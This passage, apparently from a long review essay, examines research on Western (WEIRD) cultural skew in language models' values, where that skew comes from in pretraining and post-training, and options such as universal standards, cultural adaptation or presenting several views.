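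An independent test supports neither side fully. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues ran newer versions of both models, GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, 100 times in each language. In Chinese, the models attributed behaviour slightly more to the group (*d* = 0.34) and slightly less to the individual (*d* = 0.23), as Lu and colleagues would expect. But when describing pictures, they mentioned more objects in English, the reverse of the expected pattern.

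On a triad-style task, the average scores for relational pairing were almost identical in the two languages, 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English, because language had large but opposite effects on the two models. ERNIE scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English, the opposite of what Lu and colleagues predict. From the published averages, GPT-4o must have scored about 8.9 in Chinese and 7.3 in English, as they predict.

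Results on other tasks are just as mixed. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o described images more holistically in Japanese than in English, with Spanish close to English. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) tested how models interpret words like "this" and "that" from different people's viewpoints. Chinese and English speakers differed, but the models answered much the same way in both languages. Language seems to affect some models on some tasks, but it is probably not yet possible to predict which.

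Even a reliable language effect would not refute the WEIRD finding. Lu and colleagues compared a model's answers in Chinese with its answers in English. To show that the skew disappears in Chinese, researchers would also need to find that the model's answers in Chinese are close to those of people in China.

### From questionnaires to advice

Many people ask chatbots for advice, but most never give them a values survey. Scenarios may also produce more stable results than surveys. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reworded its prompts in five ways and found that answers to a standard values questionnaire varied by 9.3% of their average, against 2.5% for decisions in concrete scenarios. But Khan and colleagues' cover letters show that practical tasks can be unstable too.

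Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas on matters such as an arranged marriage, ageing parents and a family's objections to therapy. He varied the language and whether the user named one of ten countries as home, and collected 840 responses. Two other AI models scored the advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than a benchmark for each country based on the WVS. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. Japan was the only country for which the advice was more collectivist than the benchmark, by 0.43 points. He suggests that the models rely on an outdated stereotype of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded.

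The benchmark has serious problems. Jeripity Venkata uses question 45 of the survey to measure attitudes to divorce, but the World Values Survey (2023) data file for Australia lists it as greater respect for authority. He uses question 71 to measure deference to authority, but the World Values Survey (2024) file for the United States lists it as confidence in the government. He uses question 75 to measure views on gender roles, but the World Values Survey (2023) file for Germany lists it as confidence in universities. The scaling also looks wrong. Japan gets the maximum of 5.00 on two of the five benchmark questions, which would require every Japanese respondent to have given the same extreme answer.

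These errors matter because nearly all of the contrast between countries comes from the benchmark. The advice averaged about 3.9 for Nigerian users and 3.7 for Japanese users, while the benchmarks were about 2.1 and 4.1. The figures of +1.85 and −0.43 are therefore weak evidence of how the models treat Nigerians and Japanese differently, and the stereotype explanation has little support.

The scores from before the subtraction are more useful. Advice to Indian users came out close to the balanced score of 3, and advice to users from the other nine countries was more individualist. This matches the direction of the survey results and does not depend on the faulty benchmark. The models also adapted somewhat to the user's country. When users wrote in their own language, naming their country lowered the average score from 3.94 to 3.74. Language again had no consistent effect. With the country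 named, Claude's advice was more collectivist in the user's own language than in English, Gemini's was more individualist, and GPT-5.4's did not differ significantly.

The scores are rough, because the two AI judges agreed only moderately (a correlation of .575) and nobody from the countries concerned checked their scoring. The dilemmas may also encourage individualist advice. In most of them, the user expresses a wish that the family opposes, such as "I do not want to give up my career", and a sympathetic adviser in many cultures might side with the person asking.

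## Where the skew comes from and whether it is a fault

Atari and colleagues mostly blame the skew on the training text ("WEIRD in, WEIRD out"). If they are right, it comes from the people who write online, largely in English. Others blame the developers who shape a model afterwards, in post-training. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by comparing models from different countries and by comparing the same model before and after post-training.

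### Chinese models with American answers

If developers passed on their own culture, Chinese models should answer more like Chinese people than American models do. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten models from each country a 36-item questionnaire about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity, and 19 WVS questions on whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified. They compared each model's average answers with those of individual Chinese and American respondents. Because they standardized the answers first, their similarity score works like a correlation.

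All the models resembled the Americans more than the Chinese. On the WVS questions, similarity to Chinese respondents was .30 lower than similarity to Americans, and a model's origin changed this gap by only .03, from roughly .32 for American models to .29 for Chinese ones. The WVS comparison covers 15 of the 20 models, because the other five each refused at least one question every time it was asked. Asking in the respondents' own language and telling the model that it was a national of their country each raised similarity by about .04.

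The main comparison already matched Chinese respondents with answers given in Chinese, a check that Lu and colleagues' study lacked, and the skew remained.

The title "Thinking in America" is still too specific, because the study included only two human populations and the models could be closer to Swedes or Uruguayans than to Americans. A few questions also account for much of the WVS gap, especially those about homosexuality, casual sex, corporal punishment and claiming benefits one is not entitled to. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) compared eight models with six countries on Hofstede's dimensions. Five models came closest to the United States, and DeepSeek's models were the farthest from China. But two American models, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, strongly resembled Iran, which is a reason to distrust the finer details.

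*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. The study asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with statements from a debating website. For example, the American models generally agreed that "Unpaid internships should be banned", while the Chinese models tended to disagree. On all six dimensions, the models' answers broadly followed the pattern of people in the country where each model was developed.

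For this comparison, however, the researchers kept only the statements on which the two groups of models had disagreed. Their result shows which way the models differ when they disagree, but not how often they agree. It is compatible with Haslett and colleagues' finding, because Chinese and American models could give mostly similar, American-leaning answers and still differ slightly in the direction of their home countries.

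### Before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared base models from seven developers with their post-trained versions. They described disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked which had acted less justifiably, so that a habit of picking the first answer would not look like a preference. They measured preferences in log-odds:

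log-odds = ln(*P*(favoured country) / *P*(other country))

On a scale where 0 means no preference, the base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 for China, close to neutral, while the post-trained version scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Much of the preference remained when the researchers told the post-trained version to be as neutral as possible.

The other developers' results are less dramatic. Post-training moved six of the seven models in the direction one would expect from the developer's country or region, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, and Yi, another Chinese model, moved slightly against it.

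This experiment measures which country a model's answers favor, not the model's psychological profile. A person can support their government's foreign policy and still disagree with most of their compatriots about divorce. The same seems true of Qwen, because Haslett and colleagues found that a larger model from the Qwen 2.5 family also gave answers more like Americans'.

The base models' neutral scores are also hard to interpret, because a base model may have leanings that do not show when it must choose between two letters. Bladon and Bent accept that post-training might reveal an existing preference as well as create a new one. They cannot tell whether any developer intended the change.

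*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that post-training changes values. The study followed Llama and Qwen models through post-training and recorded their positions on 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. Most of the change came early, when the models learned from example answers. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, a small Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38. After training on a different collection, the same model became more supportive of immigration instead.

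The next stage, in which models learn from preferences between rival answers, usually changed their positions little. In the standard datasets, the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. When the researchers built pairs with different values, this stage changed the models' positions too. This is a problem for the proposal in "Which Humans?" to recruit a wider range of raters, because raters cannot do much if both answers express the same values.

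One company's choices can also spread to others through WildChat, since anyone who trains on it is training on GPT-3.5's answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found that one model can pass opinions to another even through training examples that contain no opinion questions. They also trained models on mixtures of answers typical of two American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. When most of the examples matched one group, the models gave that group's answers in an even larger share of cases, at least on questions the training had covered. A modest imbalance between countries might grow in the same way, though the experiment did not involve national cultures.

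Post-training can also narrow a model's range. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) gave models short descriptions of real WVS respondents from 12 countries and asked them to answer as those people. The base model's answers varied 1.22 times as much as the respondents' answers. After the model was trained on example answers, the ratio fell to 0.59, and a gap opened between WEIRD and other countries. Because these answers were role-played, they do not show how the model would answer by default.

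Pretraining still matters. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that base models already distinguish internally between moral concerns such as loyalty, authority and sanctity, and that post-training alters this structure without creating it. Developers also influence pretraining when they choose the text, so the data and the developers are not fully separate explanations for the skew. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V2's developers filtered views specific to the United States out of its training data, and that the model then did worse on tests of American values.

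### An Arabic model with no position on the map

If training text determines a model's culture, a model trained for Arabic speakers should answer more like people in Arab countries. Nguyen and Ahmad use AceGPT-7B, which its makers trained further on Arabic text, to test this. But AceGPT refused to answer the question about national pride, so they left it off their map. When they filled in the midpoint of the scale as an illustration, the model landed closest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe. They do not endorse that position, and a made-up answer to one of the ten questions is a poor basis for it.

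AceGPT is better treated as a test that produced no result, though they conclude that it counts against the training-text explanation. They asked all their questions in English, and a refusal does not show that a model has no leaning. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) studied 26 models and found that, on sensitive topics, the answer behind a refusal was often closer to Middle Eastern survey data than the answers the models gave freely.

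### Which explanations survive

Models do not simply take on their makers' national values. Some evidence suggests they do when judging disputes between countries, but on moral questions Chinese models still resemble Americans more than they resemble Chinese people, even though the Chinese government requires the models to embody socialist values.

The training-text explanation is still plausible. Developers in every country need as much text as they can get, and about half the text on the web is in English, by one estimate that Haslett and colleagues cite. But nobody has isolated the effect of the training text.

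The third possibility is that developers in different countries use similar post-training methods and sometimes train on one another's output. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on answers from GPT models. Haslett and colleagues also point to the shared aim of making models "harmless". In their human data, Americans rated care for others above every other moral concern, while Chinese participants gave it only average ratings. A model trained to avoid harm might therefore look American. Haslett and colleagues offer these causes as speculation, though the experiments on post-training make them more credible.

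The most likely explanation is that pretraining gives a model a wide range of possible answers, weighted towards English-speaking societies, and post-training then makes some of them the default. A good test would be to post-train copies of one base model on examples from different countries, such as Nigeria, Japan and the United States, and then compare each copy's answers with those of people in each country.

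### Would a less WEIRD model be worse?

Atari and colleagues treat the skew as something to correct. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, warn that correcting it could have a drawback, because the less WEIRD models they tested were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights. They asked five models WVS questions, and three AI judges decided by majority vote whether each answer conflicted with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or with one of three regional charters.

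The table below lists the models from most to least similar to Western countries. The second column gives the rank correlation between a model's similarity to each country and whether that country is Western. The remaining columns give the percentage of answers the judges counted as violations.

| Model | Match with Western countries | Universal Declaration | ASEAN (Southeast Asia) | Arab Charter | African Charter |
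| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

The figure of 2% to 4% comes from comparing Qwen and BLOOM with GPT-4, which did best under every charter. The pattern mostly disappears when they are compared with GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD model. Qwen ties with GPT-3.5 under the Universal Declaration, and BLOOM has fewer violations than GPT-3.5 under all three regional charters. GPT-4's advantage could easily come from something other than its WEIRDness, since the five models also differ in age, size and training.

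The judging is too rough to support differences of a few points. The judges agreed with human labels on 91% of a random sample of 150 answers, but if about 14% of answers are violations, a judge that never found one would be right about 86% of the time. Some of the "violations" are also descriptions rather than value judgements. GPT-4 and BLOOM said that opposition candidates are prevented from running "fairly often", which would be accurate in many countries, but the judges counted it as a breach of political rights.

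Individual questions provide a stronger argument for Zhou and colleagues' position, because they show that an answer can be WEIRD without being wrong. In New Zealand, 91% of respondents said that a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 23% in Tajikistan. GPT-3.5 also answered "never". Moving its answer towards the Tajik average would make the model more representative but, on almost any view of human rights, worse.

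Resembling Western views does not make an answer right either. GPT-3.5, whose answers resembled those of Western countries, agreed that a man should always know where his girlfriend or wife is. Nor are human rights exclusively Western, since governments in Asia, Africa and the Middle East wrote the regional charters.

### Resemblance, choice and justification

Much of this dispute confuses three questions: whose answers a model resembles, who chose its values, and whose values it ought to have. Surveys can measure only resemblance. Chinese officials have a say in the values of Chinese models, yet those models' answers still resemble those of Americans. Sometimes nobody chose a model's values, as when it picks up opinions from another model's output.

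Developers' published principles mainly concern what values a model should have. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. In the 2023 version, Anthropic drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and told the model to prefer answers least likely to offend a non-Western audience or people from less industrialized or less wealthy societies. In the much longer version of January 2026, Anthropic says it wants people from many traditions to have reason to welcome Claude, and warns against flattening the world's diversity. OpenAI, in the 2025 version of its Model Spec, tells its models to describe different cultural perspectives on moral questions without taking a side, except where fundamental human rights are at stake, as with slavery.

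Good intentions about cultural difference do not determine which people a model resembles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still fell in the self-expressive half of Nguyen and Ahmad's map. Public consultation changes who chooses a model's values, but it can keep the same skew. The roughly 1,000 members of the public who helped Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project write a constitution in 2023 were all American.

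### Three ways to handle cultural difference

One option is to hold every model to a single standard wherever it is used. Zhou and colleagues suggest writing human rights principles into a model's constitution, though they expect this would only partly resolve the tension. A shared standard is predictable, and it protects people whose neighbours or government would deny them equal treatment.

The best objection is that broad principles leave the hard cases open, so whoever interprets the principles decides those cases. When two of the researchers checked answers against the Universal Declaration, they disagreed about whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is a personal preference. "Harmless" has the same problem, since a model's answers rejecting corporal punishment reflect a view of harm that some parents would dispute.

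A second option is to adapt to the user's culture, which seems more respectful. A user in Jakarta, for example, may reasonably want advice that takes local family obligations into account. But adaptation often goes wrong. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study by Anthropic in which naming a country in the prompt helped only a little and often added stereotypes. National models don't reliably solve this problem either. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) reports cases in which they did much worse on local culture than foreign models.

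Further training can also help one group and hurt another. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) trained a Polish model on the groups it simulated worst, which were American. Its average error fell, but elderly Chinese people then became the group it simulated worst.

Better methods may fix some of these problems, but they will not remove the main objection that a country's average is a poor guide to the person asking. On the moral questionnaire that Haslett and colleagues used, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. Ziaei's most accurate model reproduced only 11% of the spread of opinion among Nigerians, compared with 70% to 87% for WEIRD countries. A Nigerian woman who asks about leaving a marriage may be asking because she disagrees with the people around her.

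Adapting to an individual's stated values avoids much of this. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, descriptions built from respondents' values predicted survey answers better than country labels did, with the largest gains for under-represented countries. However, a chatbot would have to learn those values from its user, and it would still need a way to handle conflicts between them and local norms. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that post-training made DeepSeek and Mistral models more likely to follow cultural norms, and Llama more likely to favour personal preferences.

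The third option is to present several views and let the user decide. This works better for a question about euthanasia than for a request to draft a letter to one's father, because the letter has to take some tone towards him. More seriously, somebody must choose which views to include and which questions count as open. Few people would want a balanced discussion of whether a man may beat his wife. OpenAI's exception for fundamental rights deals with cases like that, but only by bringing back a shared standard.
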